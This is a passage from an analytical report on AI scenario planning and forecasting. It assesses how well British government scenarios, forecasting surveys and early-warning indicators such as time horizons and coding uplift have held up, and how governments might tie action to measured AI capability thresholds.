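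| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off, which absorbs its themes | Augmented Growth fills its place in the set |

The 2023 scenarios anticipated some important developments. In "AI 'Wild West'", many organisations, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. China has since become the leader in models that anyone can download, and in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' cost. The Government Office for Science was also right to expect that a few large companies would dominate frontier AI for the next few years, and to warn that general models would become difficult to test for every use.

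The "AI Disappoints" scenario has been the least accurate so far. In it, investors lose interest and look for the next big development, but the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. That part of the scenario could still prove accurate if there is a crash before 2030. The office now says that AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, because companies could find new uses for existing models even if progress slowed.

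"AI Disrupts the Workforce" identified a real danger but probably the wrong cause. It described narrow systems, each built for a particular job, replacing workers, whereas general models do most of the damage in the 2026 version. The office also changed the adoption score because it realised that AI could not displace workers widely unless many firms used it. This was just as true in 2023, so the original combination was already incoherent, but the experts missed it in their checks.

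The reverse happened with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", which had a safety score of 4 although one of its systems might have become too capable for anyone to test fully. A system can look safe because nobody has found its faults. In Take-Off, the office makes the hidden faults explicit and lowers the score to 1, so officials reading the table no longer get the impression that the most powerful AI is well controlled.

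### How long does a scenario last?

The best models' time horizon grew 180-fold between March 2024 and February 2026, according to the office's own figures. The 2023 edition had warned that parts of it might soon become dated. The full version came out 15 months after its stated date, and by then the best models' time horizon had grown from about four minutes to an hour or more.

The office tried to make its scenarios last by describing outcomes in 2030 instead of particular models. This worked fairly well, because a scenario in which two companies control most AI is still useful after both have replaced all their products. The 2023 report's account of the models then available went out of date much faster. It described their abilities in planning, reasoning and mathematics as limited, but the 2026 edition describes systems that outperform specialists with doctorates on some science questions.

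But scenarios about outcomes may last partly because they are vague. In the 2023 "Wild West" scenario, "moderately capable" AI scored 3 for capability, while in the scenario's successor it scores 1. The scale is relative, so these scores don't show how much the expected ability changed. A department that had planned for "moderately capable" AI could have kept using the phrase without noticing that its meaning had shifted.

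Numbers become outdated sooner, but officials can see when this happens. In the OECD's "stall" scenario, AI completes four-hour tasks in 2030, but Claude Opus 4.5 passed that mark before the OECD published the scenario. The AI Digest survey's reference figures also became outdated when OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent around the time the survey opened. The organisers did not update them until several weeks later.

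A scenario set could combine the advantages of both by keeping its description of companies, jobs and governments for several years and putting AI's measured abilities in a separate annex with an expiry date. The office already has such an annex and would only have to update it every few months.

### Has foresight changed any decisions?

The Government Office for Science says that its 2023 scenarios are "in regular demand" and that departments have used them widely. This is the office's own account, and it measures use rather than effect, since a team can spend a day testing a policy against five futures and then leave the policy unchanged. The health department's adaptation of the 2026 set is better evidence, because its officials did substantial further work, but it does not show that the scenarios changed a budget.

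Evidence of foresight's influence is clearer in other fields. In 2007, the office's Foresight programme published a long-term study of obesity, and in January 2008 the government responded with a national strategy backed by £372 million. The study wasn't the only cause, since obesity was already a prominent issue, and obesity in England remained high despite the strategy.

For years, British governments listed a pandemic among the country's most serious risks. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that they had prepared for the wrong pandemic, concentrating on influenza, and had not acted on many lessons from their own exercises. The warning was correct, but it failed to protect people because officials planned around one scenario and nobody had to carry out the recommendations.

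The AI scenarios avoid the mistake of planning for a single future, but it is unclear whether they affect policy. A department could test this by writing down its preferred policy before a workshop, recording what it changed afterwards and publishing both a year later. This wouldn't prove that the new policy was better, but it would at least show whether the workshop had changed anything.

### Would the proposed repairs work?

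Britain took 32 months to replace its first scenarios, while the AI Futures Project aims for an update every quarter. Even this small, specialised team was late with its second update of 2026, hence the "Q2.5" in its title. Frequent updates also bring noise. A ministry that moved its deadlines with the Metaculus median would have postponed them by ten months between October 2025 and July 2026, then brought them forward by almost a year by October. It would be better to update the evidence every quarter and change the plan only after a large or lasting change in the evidence.

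It is hard to assign probabilities to scenarios that overlap, so the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would, at the end of 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the fastest scenario was 23 percent. This isn't quite a probability, because someone might give that answer if they were sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose the scenario, or if they saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would. Probabilities for specific events would avoid this ambiguity.

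**Early-warning indicators.** The AI Futures Project watches AI companies' revenue, time horizons and "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. Its authors assume that AI could replace a leading company's programmers at an uplift of about 20. In a simple version of their model, the extra speed, u − 1, doubles every five months, so the number of months left is

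5 × log₂(19 / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift. The result depends heavily on whose estimate of u one believes:

| Estimate of today's uplift | Source | Months left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downwards | 44 |
| 2 | Median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its own staff, which may be biased upwards | 13 |

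This indicator could therefore mean that a government has either one year to prepare or almost four. People can also disagree about what a clear measurement implies. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) notes that some researchers expect automated AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be so dramatic. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey to find out where experts disagree most. Governments should also find this out before they choose an indicator, because an indicator can't settle a disagreement if both sides expect the same reading.

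Indicators of harm would also help. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters predicted AI's effects less accurately than its test scores partly because good data on those effects was scarcer. Counts of successful AI-assisted attacks or of workers replaced by AI would be more relevant to most ministries than another programming test, although they would give less warning.

AI companies have gone further than governments in agreeing on actions in advance. Anthropic's policy ties stricter safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, and in May 2025 the company activated its third level of protection for a new model. This is a documented case of a warning written years earlier leading to action. But companies can also change their own rules. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked dangers in April 2025, while AI Digest's forecasters were waiting to see whether persuasion's rating would go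 up.

A government could make such a rule harder to drop by putting it in law, but it would have to decide how to handle uncertain measurements. Suppose ministers had agreed to act once AI reached a 50 percent time horizon of 24 hours. METR's best estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of about five hours to more than 60. In February 2026, a rule based on the upper limit of that interval would have required the government to act at once, while a rule based on the best estimate would not have required any action.

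The right choice depends on how much harm a false alarm would do. Hiring more specialists or requiring incident reports is cheap and easy to reverse, so the upper limit makes sense as a trigger. A ban on training larger models would be expensive and hard to undo, so legislators would want stronger evidence. Small steps tied to successive thresholds would waste less than one drastic step if the measurements turned out to be wrong.

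### Does foresight feed the hype?

Sceptics argue that much AI foresight makes rapid progress seem more certain than it is. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) argues that even the slowest of the institute's three scenarios for 2030 describes something close to AGI. People who expect much less progress have no scenario that fits their view, and readers may take "slow progress" to be the cautious forecast. The institute also initially presented the 23 percent figure as an ordinary probability.

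Good Judgment makes a related complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), that the institute's summary of one survey sounded more optimistic about AI's ability to forecast than the full report. Good Judgment sells forecasts by people, so it has a commercial reason to object, but readers can compare the summary with the report.

People who publish predictions often have something to gain from them. Anthropic, which raises money to build advanced AI, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction specific enough to check and gave it about a 6 percent chance. Governments have interests as well. Britain wrote its 2023 scenarios for an AI safety summit it was hosting and deliberately left out largely benign futures.

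Independent forecasts have often tempered the hype, however. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. On one test, the panel's members predicted a score of 14 percent and AI soon scored 33 percent, so it seems unlikely that the panel was meant to exaggerate. Public grading also exposes mistakes. The AI Futures Project reported its faulty graph and its failed prediction about China, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of the 23 percent figure after the criticism.

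This is a good answer to the charge that foresight always exaggerates, but it only partly answers the charge that foresight serves whoever pays for it. A sponsor can influence the results by choosing the questions, without changing any forecasts. Forecasters have answered many questions about programming tests, for which AI companies publish scores, but far fewer about whether hospitals or courts work better with AI. A government that commissions foresight could let outsiders propose some of the questions and have someone other than the authors grade the answers.
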